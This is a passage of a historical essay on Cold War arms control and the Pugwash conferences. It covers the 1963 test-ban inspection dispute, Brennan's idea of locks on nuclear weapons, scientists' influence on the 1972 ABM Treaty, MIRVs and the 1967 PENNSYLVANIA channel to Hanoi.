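Dean denied it, and his *Telegram 3127 from New York, February 25* (1963) describes two conversations with Kuznetsov. In late October 1962, Kuznetsov asked whether the United States could accept two or three stations and two or three inspections by invitation. Dean answered "emphatically no", but added that if Moscow accepted obligatory inspection in principle, "they would find us reasonable". On 7 November, Kuznetsov read him a memorandum from Khrushchev with the same numbers and said that Dean had earlier spoken of a "small" number. Dean then explained that "small" meant nearer to eight or ten than to two or three. Kuznetsov replied, "then there can be no agreement".

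Eight to ten inspections a year was already a concession, because Washington had previously asked for one inspection for every five unidentified tremors. That meant 12 a year if there were 60 such tremors, as Soviet scientists had claimed, and up to 20 if there were 100.

The evidence favours Dean on the figure but does not exclude a misunderstanding. There is no American record of what the two men said in October. Alexander Akalovsky, who interpreted for Dean, backed his denial that he had ever named so low a figure, but Dean's account mentions Akalovsky only at the November meeting. Dean was also defending his reputation about four months after the conversation. Soviet officials gave inconsistent figures. Khrushchev wrote of two to four inspections, whereas Kuznetsov told the Geneva disarmament conference in February 1963 that Dean had been willing to accept three. A Soviet note written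 at the time of the October conversation might settle the matter.

Moscow had other grounds for expecting flexibility. In July 1962 Dean had said that it might become possible to do without international control stations, and the Kennedy administration quickly disowned the remark, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Towards a Test Ban*. In September three American scientists had endorsed "very few" inspections. A Soviet government hoping for three inspections could read "very few", "small" and "reasonable" as meaning three.

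However, these hints cannot explain where the Soviet number came from, because Moscow had already offered three inspections in 1960 and, by Dean's account, Kuznetsov mentioned two or three before Dean gave any figure. The hints may explain why Khrushchev expected the offer to succeed, but if Dean told the truth, Kuznetsov had known for six weeks that the Americans wanted eight to ten. Perhaps nobody made this clear to Khrushchev, or he thought Washington was bargaining.

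Kennedy had privately authorised William Foster, the head of the US arms control agency, to go as low as five inspections when the two sides met in January 1963. The Soviet negotiators would not go above three.

By March better instruments had allowed the Americans to reduce their public demand to seven inspections. Witnesses told a congressional committee that the Soviet Union had about 170 shallow earthquakes a year above magnitude 4. Seismologists outside the country could definitely identify 20 of these and had some evidence about another 75. Seven inspections would cover about one in eleven of the remaining 75, compared with the one in five that the Americans had wanted before. The witnesses also described the black boxes as large underground vaults, sealed between visits by the commission's staff. They estimated that the boxes would improve identification by 15 to 60 per cent.

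The lowest number of annual inspections Kennedy would accept was now two more than the highest Khrushchev would offer. Burr and Montford doubt that closing this gap would have produced a treaty, because other problems remained. In March 1963 Khrushchev told the British ambassador that he "would add not a single one". He said that Western scientists who wanted inspections were government employees trying to get spies into the Soviet Union. Six months earlier he had cited the scientists' agreement as a reason to move quickly.

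### The treaty without inspectors

Leaving out underground tests removed the need for inspectors and black boxes. Each government could use its own instruments to watch for tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The United States had proposed such a ban in 1959, 1961 and 1962. Khrushchev had insisted that a halt to underground tests accompany it, because otherwise each side would keep improving its weapons.

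Khrushchev dropped that condition in a speech in East Berlin on 2 July 1963. When the American and British envoys, Averell Harriman and Lord Hailsham, met him in Moscow on 15 July, he withdrew all his concessions on inspection and agreed to the limited ban. The negotiators finished the text that month, and the three governments signed it on 5 August.

Several things had made an agreement more likely. The missile crisis of October 1962 had frightened both governments. Kennedy, Macmillan and Khrushchev had exchanged secret letters, and Norman Cousins had carried messages between Washington and Moscow. In June Kennedy had given a conciliatory speech at American University, which Khrushchev called the best by any president since Roosevelt. The Soviet quarrel with China was also getting worse. The CIA thought Khrushchev wanted to isolate China, slow the spread of nuclear weapons and relax tensions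 in Europe, which might let him cut defence spending. Kennedy too hoped a treaty would put pressure on China's nuclear programme.

The US Joint Chiefs of Staff supported the treaty on condition that the country kept up an "aggressive" programme of underground tests. Underground testing became routine, and detecting it remained a problem until American scientists took seismometers to the Soviet test site at Semipalatinsk in the 1980s.

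Rubinson's review cites people close to the negotiations who credited the Pugwash conferences, but he was cautious about how fully anyone could assess their effect. The letters of 1962 provide firmer evidence than such tributes usually do. In them, Khrushchev named Pugwash as the origin of an idea that he then offered to the United States. The offer went beyond his government's previous reliance on instruments outside the other side's territory.

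But the black boxes were part of the negotiations for a comprehensive ban, which failed. The treaty that succeeded was an older Western proposal, which Khrushchev accepted for reasons that had little to do with seismology. Pugwash may have helped to keep the two governments talking through the winter, and the scientists' endorsement may have made it easier for Khrushchev to accept, for a few months, some inspection. It is much harder to argue that the 1963 treaty depended on them. Dean had told Kuznetsov that he was highly sceptical of the "so called Pugwash reports" on automatic stations because no trained American seismologist had been present, which was also Kennedy's reason. In October 1963, two months after the signing, the Pugwash newsletter listed an item called "Is Pugwash becoming Sterile?" under the heading "How Others See Us" (Pugwash, 1963).

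### A combination lock for the bomb

The English conferences of 1962 also produced an unusually detailed record of one person trying to pass an idea to the other side. Donald Brennan, an American strategist at the Hudson Institute, a think-tank in New York State, was helping to plan a Soviet–American study group on arms control. His *Personal Notes on the "Pugwash" Conferences on Science & World Affairs* (Brennan, 1963) describes his private talks with Soviet participants. He drafted the notes just after the London meeting and circulated them to a few people the following May.

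One of Brennan's ideas addressed the Soviet complaint that inspectors would reveal where missiles were and so make them easy targets. He proposed making the missiles mobile and delaying the inspectors' reports. If a bomb could destroy a missile within five kilometres, for example, and a lorry could move the missile at 30 kilometres an hour, a delay of several hours would make the reported position useless. Brennan described the idea to several Soviet participants, but only Lev Artsimovich, a physicist new to Pugwash, understood it well. Artsimovich called it ingenious but not very important, and Brennan agreed.

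The other idea, about the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, came up at lunch with Nikolai Talensky, a Soviet general who wrote on military affairs. Talensky said that a friend who commanded a division had orders not to use his nuclear weapons without permission, but might use them anyway if the division faced destruction. Brennan asked what would happen if the weapons had combination locks and only a higher authority held the combinations. This is the principle of the permissive action link, a coded lock that prevents unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon. Talensky replied that the division would have some clever fellow like Edward Teller, the American weapons physicist, who would find a way round the lock.

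Brennan then explained the idea, slowly and in English, to Vasily Emelyanov, who had headed the Soviet atomic energy authority until the year before. Emelyanov replied that it would still be possible to start a war. The physicist Igor Tamm showed no more interest. As far as Brennan could remember, Tamm said something about the need for general and complete disarmament.

Artsimovich reacted differently. Brennan drew him a bomb with a lock, a custodian who did not know the combination, and a line to a distant headquarters that had it. After ten or fifteen seconds Artsimovich remarked that the headquarters might be the White House or the Kremlin. After another twenty he saw that an enemy would have a strong reason to attack the headquarters, since nobody could unlock the weapons without it. Brennan suggested protected alternative headquarters and secure communications. He admitted that a lock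 might stop a weapon from working when its owner needed it, but thought engineers could keep that risk small. Artsimovich put the sketch in his pocket without asking whether the United States was installing such locks, and Brennan did not tell him.

Brennan had no doubt that the idea was new to Artsimovich and that Artsimovich would take it home, but the notes end before anyone could check whether he did. Brennan was unsure how close Artsimovich was to the weapons programme. He had heard that Artsimovich ran Soviet research on fusion power, and another Westerner had guessed that Artsimovich had led the development of the Soviet hydrogen bomb. Brennan recognised that if Artsimovich was no longer in touch with the weapons designers, his surprise revealed little about whether Soviet weapons already had locks.

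Moscow also had other ways to learn of the idea. In August 1962 Roswell Gilpatric, the US deputy secretary of defense, gave a speech that discussed precautions against accidental or unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. A Pentagon official airmailed copies to London, where Brennan and the economist Wassily Leontief handed them to most of the Soviet participants who spoke English. One of these participants promised to circulate the speech at home. Soviet engineers could also have thought of a lock themselves. So even if they later fitted one, a historian could credit Artsimovich's sketch only with evidence from Moscow that he passed it to someone with authority over the weapons and that this person acted on it.

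## 1964–1972: missile defence and the ABM Treaty

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in May 1972, limited the systems each could build to shoot down incoming nuclear missiles. Pugwash scientists have a better claim to have influenced this treaty than any other arms control agreement. In 1964 Soviet participants dismissed an American proposal to ban missile defences. American scientists then worked hard to change Soviet minds, and eight years later the Soviet government agreed to do without almost all such defences. But Soviet leaders also had other reasons to sign, and few records show what their own scientists told them.

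### Why a defence could be dangerous

The American case against ABM systems, known as the strategic stability argument, has two parts. The first is that missile defences can lead to arms races. A government that sees its rival building a defence will worry that its own missiles no longer deter an attack, and the simplest remedy is to build enough extra warheads to overwhelm the defence. Military planners tend to assume the worst about a rival's equipment, so even a defence that would fail in a war can set off this build-up.

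The other half of the argument is about crises. A defence can stop only a limited number of warheads, so it works better against a small attack than a large one. A country that has already lost most of its missiles to a first strike can retaliate only with a small attack.

In a hypothetical example, two countries have 1,000 warheads each, and one also has 150 interceptors, each with a 0.8 probability of stopping one warhead. On average, the defence stops 120 warheads. If the rival launches everything, 880 warheads arrive. But if the defended country strikes first and leaves its rival with 200 warheads, only 80 arrive. The defence cuts the full attack by 12 per cent and the retaliation by 60 per cent. In a crisis, the defended country would therefore have a reason to strike first, and its rival, knowing this, would be tempted to fire before it lost its missiles.

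The same figures show how an arms race could start. To land 200 warheads after a first strike, the rival now needs 320 to survive. If one warhead in five survives, it must own 1,600 instead of 1,000. The 150 interceptors would then have led to 600 new warheads, and a full attack would land 1,480 on the defended country, compared with 1,000 before it had a defence.

A sceptic could answer that 80 warheads would still destroy a country's largest cities, so no sane leader would strike first. The argument also assumes that nuclear forces exist to retaliate. According to a 2022 case study of Pugwash and the ABM Treaty, written for philanthropists who want to reduce the risk of war, the Soviet military of the early 1960s still aimed to strike first if an American attack seemed imminent. Officers who planned that way had little reason to worry about how defences would affect a crisis.

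The arms-race half of the argument held up better. *The Role of Scientists in Reducing Nuclear Threats* (von Hippel, 2025) reports that the Soviet Union began deploying interceptors around Moscow in 1962 and 1963 and eventually built 64. The United States responded, von Hippel writes, with multiple-warhead missiles, which added thousands of warheads to its arsenal. American planners also targeted the defences themselves. Unredacted's *Declassified SAC History Indicates Massive Nuclear Strikes Planned Against Soviet Anti-Missile Sites* (2017) quotes General Lee Butler, who took over the US Strategic Air Command in 1991 and learned that the war plan called for dropping "scores of thermonuclear warheads" on the edge of Moscow. An official history covering the first half of 1968 had already described plans for such attacks.

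### The first attempts at persuasion

Pugwash met at Udaipur, India, in January 1964. Jack Ruina, an American engineer who had managed Pentagon research on missile defence, argued for a ban on defensive systems. Mikhail Millionshchikov, the engineer who led the Soviet Pugwash group, later recalled that his side had not even thought the proposal worth analysing. The Soviet scientists assumed that nobody could ban defences without dealing with offensive missiles too. With the destruction of the Second World War so fresh in memory, he said, they could not put the idea of banning defences "to our own public let alone to ourselves". His recollection appears in the National Security Archive's *U.S.-Soviet Discussions*, an American record of a meeting in December 1967.

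A large conference once or twice a year gave the Americans little time to answer such objections. The Soviet–American Disarmament Study Group, which Donald Brennan was helping to plan in 1962, gave them a smaller forum. Kubbig (1996), in *Communicators in the Cold War*, traces the idea to the Moscow Pugwash conference of 1960 and argues that the scientists needed a small group to make their expertise count. Paul Doty, a Harvard biochemist, led the American side, and Millionshchikov secured the cooperation of the Soviet Academy of Sciences. The group's papers, described in the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *RG XXI-B*, show that the Ford Foundation began paying for the work in 1963. The first joint meeting took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from 7 to 20 June 1964. It was off the record, and its subjects included anti-missile systems.

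Two American scientists who met Millionshchikov before and after the informal talks of 1964 recalled that he was deeply sceptical of their argument in January and more sympathetic later that year. The 2022 case study treats their testimony as strong evidence that the dialogue changed his mind. Von Hippel likewise names Millionshchikov and the physicist Lev Artsimovich as the two senior Soviet scientists who heard the argument in 1964 and then helped persuade their government.

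The testimony comes from the people who did the persuading, though, and other Soviet participants did not change their minds. That October, General Nikolai Talensky, the military writer who had discussed combination locks with Brennan in 1962, published a defence of anti-missile systems. Contact also became harder as the war in Vietnam grew. The American Academy's history of the group lists a follow-up meeting in Moscow in March 1965, but its files show that the Americans were still preparing in April and May for a Moscow meeting. The Americans cancelled a meeting planned for Paris in September 1966. At the end of 1967, Doty said that he regretted three years without close contact.

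Jeremy Stone, an American arms control researcher who wrote background papers for Doty's group in 1964 and 1965, travelled to Moscow himself in the 1960s to argue against ABM systems. Brennan went in September 1965. Soviet specialists could also read American strategic writing without meeting any Americans. Brennan's notes on his 1962 conversations, now in the Meselson Archive, record Talensky's claim that people in the Soviet Union took Western strategic theories very seriously. Brennan believed him because Talensky seemed to have learned the theories from translations or from colleagues who read English and never came to Pugwash.

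### Kosygin at Glassboro

In June 1967, at a meeting in Glassboro, New Jersey, President Lyndon Johnson and his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, pressed the Soviet prime minister, Alexei Kosygin, to limit missile defences. Kosygin defended them as weapons that saved lives and wanted any talks to cover offensive weapons as well. Three years after Millionshchikov's reported change of mind, the American argument had either not reached Kosygin or not convinced him.

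Soviet experts were by then divided. At a Pugwash conference that year a leading Soviet scientist spoke in favour of limiting ABM systems, and a military official in the same delegation spoke against it. Political leaders in Moscow learned of the dispute, according to the 2022 case study, which draws the episode from Matthew Evangelista's research. In July the weapons physicist Andrei Sakharov wrote to urge the party leadership to accept the American proposal for a moratorium on missile defences. Sakharov had never attended Pugwash, so at least one eminent Soviet scientist came to favour limits without taking part in it.

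American intelligence followed the Soviet argument. The National Security Council's *Soviets Invite US Scientists to Arms Control Meeting* (1967) contains a CIA report on Millionshchikov's efforts to bring Doty's group to Moscow. He had failed to get permission in late 1966 and blamed the fighting in Vietnam. In 1967 Vladimir Pavlichenko, the KGB's man at the first Pugwash conference, told the Americans that approval had come "from the top". In an informal comment, the CIA added that most Soviet scientists seemed to favour arms control talks and wanted to prevent an ABM race. They complained that the chief obstacle was the military, which had more influence with Kosygin. In its covering note, the National Security Council took the invitation as a sign of interest but warned that it could be a "fishing expedition" before official talks.

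By the time the group met, the United States had decided to build a "thin" ABM system, meant to stop a small attack by China. In a letter to Millionshchikov three weeks before the meeting, Doty (1967) wrote that it seemed "almost too late" to prevent another round of the arms race. He proposed that the two sides first work out how each saw the race, then look for points at which they could stop it.

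### Three days in Moscow

The meeting opened on 28 December 1967 at the House of Scientists. The American delegation included Doty, Ruina, Jerome Wiesner and Henry Kissinger, a Harvard professor and White House consultant. Doty explained that stability required each side to have a secure second strike and neither to have a first strike. He said ABM systems and multiple warheads were undermining both conditions because each side assumed the worst about the other and overreacted.

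The Americans could now point to their own country as evidence. Aleksandr Shchukin, a radio engineer and lieutenant general, asked whether they meant that ABM systems had caused the United States to develop multiple warheads. George Rathjens, an American weapons analyst, said yes. Ruina added that Soviet ABM work had weakened American opponents of missile defence, who found it hard to argue for restraint while the Soviet Union went ahead.

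The Soviet participants accepted part of this. Anatoly Blagonravov, a specialist in rockets and machines, thought everyone would welcome a perfect shield, but said that real defences were imperfect, so their effect on offensive weapons needed study. He thought missiles would become more accurate and reliable whatever the other side did about defence, but conceded that defences could affect how many a country built. Shchukin repeated at length the Soviet view that improving defences was always right and perfectly moral.

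Shchukin also criticised the idea of a thin system, saying that a defence too small to affect the balance between the two sides would be a "cobweb" that stopped nothing. Millionshchikov observed that no country could build an absolutely thick system, so in a sense every system was thin. Doty suggested that an agreement might allow each side the same number of interceptors and radars, few enough to leave deterrence intact.

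Missile defence also complicated disarmament. Wiesner had once suggested that each side could manage with 100 to 200 rockets, an idea close to the Soviet proposal for a "minimum umbrella" of nuclear weapons. He warned that a defence would be extremely unsettling at such low numbers. In the invented example, 150 interceptors would reduce a 200-warhead attack to 80 warheads, even without a prior first strike. Two countries with ABM systems would therefore find it harder to agree to deep cuts in their missiles.

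The record suggests that the Americans did not simply convert Millionshchikov in 1964. He said that the Americans had changed their views, and that he was very satisfied to hear them discuss offensive and defensive weapons together. Wiesner confirmed this in his paper for the meeting, writing that Americans had previously proposed banning defences, that Soviet participants had wanted to limit both kinds of weapon together, and that "we agree that this is the practical problem". Millionshchikov was not ready to take even these questions to his government. He said that if he recommended them to a leader, the leader would examine him like a student, and he did not yet know the answers.

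But Soviet thinking had moved since Udaipur. The agenda Millionshchikov proposed in 1967 included reducing ABM systems and keeping them thin. He may also have sounded less sympathetic than he was because officials from the General Staff, the Foreign Ministry and the commission that oversaw the arms industry sat in the back row. They did not join in, but their presence made this a track 1.5 meeting in practice. The participants spent much of the three days on Vietnam, and on strategic weapons they agreed on a list of questions for further study. The first was whether the two sides could find mutually acceptable limits on ABM defences.

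### From the arms talks to the treaty

The Soviet government agreed to official talks in the summer of 1968, but its invasion of Czechoslovakia that August delayed them. Doty and three colleagues cabled Millionshchikov on 1 September. He visited the Americans the following April, and the study group met again in Moscow on 30 October 1969. The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) opened in Helsinki less than three weeks later. Doty's files contain correspondence from September 1969 with the head of the American delegation.

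American opinion on missile defence was changing too. The Army had planned to put nuclear-armed interceptors in the suburbs of large cities. Residents objected, and von Hippel argues that their anger made Congress listen to scientists who thought the system too easy to defeat. But according to *The Secret History of The ABM Treaty, 1969-1972* (Burr, 2001), President Richard Nixon and Kissinger, by then his national security adviser, did not set out to ban missile defence. Early in 1969 they proposed Safeguard, a limited system that would mainly protect missile bases in the northern plains. Congress began funding two sites.

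The Soviet position changed more. In 1967 Kosygin refused to discuss defences separately from offensive weapons, but by the end of 1970 his negotiators were proposing an agreement on ABM systems alone. The United States now insisted on linking ABM limits to limits on offensive weapons. In May 1971, after a year and a half of talks, the governments agreed to concentrate on a permanent ABM treaty while also settling some limits on offensive weapons, as the Russian research institute PIR Center (2024) recounts.

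Nixon and the Soviet party leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed the ABM Treaty in Moscow on 26 May 1972. The treaty barred each country from defending its whole territory against missiles but allowed it two ABM sites, one around its capital and one around a field of long-range missiles, with no more than 100 interceptors at each. In 1974 they reduced this to one site each. An interim agreement signed with the treaty limited offensive missiles. The treaty remained in force until the United States withdrew in 2002.

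### Who could reach the leaders

Brezhnev, Kosygin and a small government commission on arms control made the main Soviet decisions. Scientists could have influenced the treaty only if the argument against ABM systems reached these people. Evangelista (2023), in *Transnational Nuclear Arms Control during the Cold War*, attributes Soviet scientists' privileged access to the respect they enjoyed. The scientists who complained in 1967 about the military's hold on Kosygin evidently felt at a disadvantage, but they could have had privileged access while the generals had even better access.

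The National Security Archive's *Participants in the December 1967 SADS conference in Moscow* lists the participants' posts, which helps to reconstruct the possible routes. The table separates what records and witnesses establish from what a historian has to infer.

| Route | What the evidence shows | What remains an inference |
|---|---|---|
| Aleksandr Shchukin | He was deputy chief of the Military-Industrial Commission, heard the American case in 1967 and later joined the Soviet SALT delegation. | The meeting changed the advice he gave. |
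| Officials in the back row | They came from the General Staff, the Foreign Ministry and the Military-Industrial Commission. | They reported the argument to the leaders, and reported it favourably. |
| Mstislav Keldysh, president of the Academy of Sciences | He gave the participants lunch on 30 December 1967. He later argued for a strategy of deterrence at a high-level meeting on offensive missiles. | He owed that view to colleagues who attended Pugwash. |
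| Millionshchikov and Artsimovich | They held senior posts in the Academy and had connections to leaders and to members of the arms control commission. | They used those connections to argue against ABM systems. |
| The KGB | Pavlichenko attended Pugwash meetings and passed on permission "from the top". | His reports explained the American argument to the leadership. |

The evidence for contact is therefore much better than the evidence for advice. The 2022 case study found very little evidence that Pugwash scientists appealed directly to the leaders about missile defence. It does not count this heavily against them, because so little is known about any advice the Soviet leadership received on arms control.

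In his 1972 report, Millionshchikov wrote that Pugwash mattered because knowledgeable people could "unofficially inform those government bodies" that handled the same problems. Evangelista lists six agreements that Millionshchikov traced to Pugwash proposals, including the ABM Treaty and the 1963 test ban treaty. Millionshchikov's standard for a Pugwash success was generous, since the 1963 treaty left out the black boxes. At the 1967 meeting, he had heard the geochemist Aleksandr Vinogradov complain that governments had not carried out a single Pugwash proposal.

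### Other reasons to sign

Soviet leaders may simply have lost faith in the technology. Their engineers had struggled with the Moscow system, and according to some internal assessments, effective missile defence was unworkable. If Brezhnev and Kosygin believed this by 1970, they gave up almost nothing by signing a treaty, and could have signed without thinking defences dangerous. Evangelista argues instead, in *Unarmed Forces*, his 1999 book on these networks, that enough optimism about ABM systems remained for the scientists' warnings to matter. The surviving evidence of what the leaders believed does not settle the question.

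Brezhnev also wanted an arms control agreement of some kind, enough to tolerate American escalation in Vietnam. In his *Foreword to Soviet-American Relations*, Henry A. Kissinger recalls that Nixon ordered the mining of North Vietnam's harbours and resumed bombing three weeks before the Moscow summit, yet Brezhnev still received him and signed the treaty. But a general wish for agreement does not explain why the agreement covered missile defence. A leader who expected a new ABM system to work would have had good reason to seek a deal on something else.

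The American Safeguard system gave the Soviet government a further motive to limit missile defences. When Kosygin rejected limits at Glassboro, only his country was deploying a defence. By 1970 the Americans were building one as well, and a treaty could stop a wealthier rival from expanding it. Von Hippel says Nixon had to use the American system as a bargaining chip because Congress had turned against it. The American programme would help explain the change in the Soviet position even if Soviet scientists had not attended Pugwash.

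Soviet leaders would have heard the strategic stability argument without Pugwash, because American officials made it too. McNamara put it to Kosygin in 1967, and American negotiators brought it to SALT. Yuriy Lebedev, a Soviet military expert at the talks, recalled in an interview for *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age* (American Archive of Public Broadcasting) that both delegations arrived thinking about offensive weapons and came to see ABM deployment as the main problem. Scientists who had known the Americans for years could perhaps make the argument more believable.

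Kissinger and the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, arranged the compromise of May 1971 through their back channel. The compromise broke a deadlock over which weapons to limit, but the Soviet side had already proposed an ABM agreement by then. Kissinger had spent three days in 1967 listening to Soviet scientists on the same subject. That may have made him a better-informed negotiator, although he and Nixon were more worried about Soviet missiles than Soviet defences.

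### Three verdicts and some objections

Kubbig makes the boldest claim, concluding that the Americans in Pugwash and Doty's group radically changed the Moscow leadership's position on ABM systems, and that the Soviet Union adopted an approach to arms control that had been alien to it. He attributes this to good timing, a lasting network and a deliberate search for common interests, and describes the two groups as an epistemic community. The record of December 1967 fits that description poorly, because the Soviet participants still disagreed with the Americans about whether defences were dangerous. It does support his point about common interests, since the discussion became easier once the Americans agreed to talk about offensive missiles as well.

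Evangelista is more careful about how influence worked. He argues that transnational groups were at times crucial to Soviet policy because they gave a closed government information and ideas, which encouraged moderate responses over hard-line ones. On missile defence, he thinks none of the other explanations is decisive without the scientists' concerns about stability. His case relies on the timing of their advocacy, their access, and the Soviet government's later use of the same arguments in public and in private talks with the Americans. The government could have used those arguments as a bargaining tactic.

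The 2022 case study largely re-examines Evangelista's evidence. It finds strong evidence that dialogue changed Soviet scientists' views, but weak evidence that those scientists changed their government's policy. It considers it about equally likely that Soviet leaders had given up on the technology and would have accepted limits anyway, or that they still had hopes for it and the scientists' warnings were crucial. The study still calls the treaty a "big win" for track-two dialogue, which it attributes to good timing, as leaders who already leaned towards an agreement could take up the scientists' case.

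One reader objected that these conclusions are inconsistent, because if the leaders were already likely to agree, the scientists raised the odds without deciding the outcome. The reader also asked for numerical probabilities in place of phrases such as "very large effects". The objection is a good one, since the study's own odds imply at most about an even chance that the scientists were crucial. That would be impressive for a few small meetings, but it is a much weaker conclusion than Kubbig's.

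A doctoral researcher in arms control asked whether the study meant that Pugwash was necessary for the treaty or only helpful. The author replied that Pugwash was probably necessary for the Soviets to propose extensive ABM limits and pursue them enthusiastically, but not for the treaty itself, since hard bargaining might have led Moscow to accept an American proposal. The researcher also warned against drawing general lessons from a case chosen because it had succeeded. The author answered that the study was meant to show how much such dialogue could achieve at its best, and that judging a typical dialogue would require other cases.

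The treaty's own effect is also open to dispute. The case study argues that it improved relations and made later negotiations easier but probably did little to slow the arms race, since neither country was about to build a nationwide defence and the Soviet stockpile kept growing quickly. The doctoral researcher wondered why scholars pay so much more attention to the ABM Treaty than to the limits on offensive weapons signed with it. Those limits applied to missile launchers and left both countries free to put more warheads on each missile.

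## 1967–1982: dialogue with governments that would not move

When the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile launchers in 1972, American engineers already knew how to put several warheads on one missile, and Soviet engineers were working on it. American scientists had warned that such missiles were dangerous, in front of Soviet colleagues and a future national security adviser, but both governments went ahead with them.

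In several cases between 1967 and 1982, people from rival states held talks that did not change policy. Some could not reach anyone with power. Others reached leaders who wanted something else or who listened more to their own military. Official negotiators also took over subjects that unofficial groups had raised.

### Several warheads on one missile

A missile with multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles, or MIRVs, releases several warheads, each aimed at a different target. Doty's outline for the December 1967 meeting in Moscow listed new missile systems, missile defences and "overreaction by each side to technological uncertainties". At the meeting, the Americans warned about multiple warheads as well as defences. The Soviet scientists had long wanted to limit offensive missiles, which was a broader demand than a ban on MIRVs.

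The United States first flight-tested MIRVs in August 1968. In January 1970 George Rathjens, who had been at the Moscow meeting, and George Kistiakowsky, Eisenhower's former science adviser, publicly urged a halt to the tests. Each side could watch the other's missile tests from a distance, but once a design had passed its tests, nobody could tell from outside how many warheads a missile carried. A ban would therefore be much harder to verify if the governments waited.

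The scientists had access to government but still failed. Henry Kissinger had sat through the three days in Moscow, and from January 1969 he was President Nixon's national security adviser. But American military leaders wanted MIRVs, which added warheads without adding missiles, and the Soviet defences around Moscow gave them a justification. The Soviet Union had not yet tested MIRVs and did not want a ban that preserved an American lead. At the official arms talks in 1970, each government offered terms that the other was almost certain to reject. The Americans proposed to ban testing and deployment, with on-site inspection, which Moscow had long refused. The Soviet side proposed to ban production and deployment but allow testing, which would have let it catch up.

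The first American missiles with MIRVs entered service in June 1970, and the Soviet Union followed in the mid-1970s. In 1974 Kissinger said he wished he had thought through the consequences of MIRVs more carefully in 1969 and 1970.

MIRVs undermined much of the expected benefit of the ABM Treaty. An American submarine with 16 Poseidon missiles, each typically armed with ten warheads, carried 160 warheads. The treaty allowed 100 interceptors at a site, so even if every interceptor destroyed a warhead, 60 would get through. Both countries kept adding warheads even though the treaty meant they no longer needed more to overwhelm a defence.

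MIRVs also brought back the temptation to strike first, which the treaty's supporters had hoped to remove. Suppose two countries each have 1,000 missiles in underground silos, and destroying a silo takes two warheads. If each missile carries one warhead, an attacker that fires everything destroys 500 silos and has no missiles left. If each carries ten, the attacker can target all 1,000 silos with 200 missiles and keep 800. Early MIRVs were too inaccurate for such an attack, and submarines at sea would have survived it. But as accuracy improved, planners on both sides worried more about their silos.

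### PENNSYLVANIA: a message to Hanoi

The Vietnam War tested contacts made through Pugwash in a different way. In June 1967 a small Pugwash group, including Kissinger, who was not yet national security adviser, met in Paris and discussed how to stop the war's escalation. Two Frenchmen, the biologist Herbert Marcovich and Raymond Aubrac, a former leader of the French Resistance, agreed to go to Hanoi. Aubrac was a friend of the North Vietnamese leader, Ho Chi Minh, who was godfather to his daughter. Washington code-named the contact PENNSYLVANIA.

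PENNSYLVANIA did not concern a technology, and the scientists' expertise gave them no special authority. It also soon became a back channel, because Kissinger carried messages that President Johnson had approved. It is therefore evidence of whether a contact made through Pugwash could reach leaders and report accurately what they said, but it offers little evidence of whether scientists could persuade them.

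The historian Robert Brigham recounts in *A Lost Chance for Peace in Vietnam* that Johnson called the French proposal "just another of those blind alleys". Robert McNamara, his defence secretary, persuaded him to let it go ahead. The two Frenchmen reached Hanoi on 24 July. Their visit to Ho was largely ceremonial, but the prime minister, Pham Van Dong, told them that talks could begin immediately if the bombing of North Vietnam stopped, and that Washington need not announce the halt.

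Johnson then approved a new offer, which Kissinger gave the Frenchmen in Paris on 17 and 18 August. The United States would stop the bombing if this would "lead promptly to productive discussions", and assumed that North Vietnam would not take military advantage of the halt. According to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on these meetings, Marcovich and Aubrac thought "if" sounded too much like a condition. They suggested a phrase that Kissinger translated as "with the understanding that", and Washington accepted it.

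To show good faith and protect the visitors, Johnson also agreed to suspend bombing within ten miles of Hanoi from 24 August, when they were due to return. But on 20 August American aircraft flew more than 200 sorties against North Vietnam, more than on any earlier day of the war. Officials blamed bad weather, which had delayed attacks planned for earlier in the month. Brigham points out that Johnson had approved an escalation on 18 August, the second day of Kissinger's meetings in Paris.

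The second trip to Hanoi never took place. On 25 August the offer went instead to Mai Van Bo, North Vietnam's representative in Paris, who would see the Frenchmen but not Kissinger while the bombing continued. Messages passed back and forth through September and October.

### What Washington heard

At a White House meeting on 26 September, the president and his advisers weighed the channel against the bombing, according to the State Department's *Notes of Meeting*. Nicholas Katzenbach, the under secretary of state, said he saw no better channel and that Hanoi's tone had become less strident. McNamara recalled that when the offer went out, "we hit Hanoi harder that day than ever before". The Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to lift the restrictions around Hanoi. Walt Rostow, who had attended the Moscow Pugwash conference of 1960 and was now national security adviser, saw no connection between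 bombing and negotiations.

Johnson complained that "we are too quick to pick up what any professor may get going", and thought Hanoi was fooling the Americans. That day he authorised an attack on an airbase at Phuc Yen, but he withdrew the order within three days.

On 29 September, in San Antonio, Texas, Johnson made the substance of the offer public. In October, according to the State Department's *Notes of Meeting*, Secretary of State Dean Rusk described the channel as a one-way conversation. McNamara expected nothing from it in the next two weeks, although he still favoured a bombing pause, partly to increase domestic support for the war.

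The channel collapsed on 20 October. The State Department's *Telegram From the Embassy in France to the Department of State* records Kissinger's account of his last conversation with the two Frenchmen, at a Paris airport. He described them as "very distraught" and told them that Washington had nothing to say. Aubrac thought it unfair to claim that Hanoi had not responded. He said that Hanoi had dropped its demand for a public declaration and that its latest message did not mention the withdrawal of American troops. Marcovich had to leave for his laboratory. Aubrac telephoned Bo, who was out, and Bo later refused to see them.

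### Did PENNSYLVANIA prepare the ground?

The intermediaries seem to have done their job well. *Settlement of the Conflict*, part of the Pentagon Papers, the Defense Department's secret history of the war, found no evidence that their wish to end the bombing had distorted their reports. It praised Kissinger's "consummate skill" and noted that both capitals treated the channel as a major one. Romanian intermediaries at about the same time, by contrast, had failed to distinguish between talks, negotiations and the terms of a settlement. Yet PENNSYLVANIA accomplished little beyond clarifying what Washington meant by taking "no advantage" of a bombing halt, and later American statements confused that point again.

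Hanoi insisted that the bombing stop without conditions, while Washington wanted some assurance about what would follow. Months before the August raids, North Vietnam had begun planning the Tet offensive, its early 1968 attack on South Vietnam's cities. Brigham argues that the raids caused the talks to fail and strengthened the hard-liners in Hanoi. The raids must have made the offer harder to believe, but Hanoi kept exchanging messages for two more months, so the raids alone do not explain the failure.

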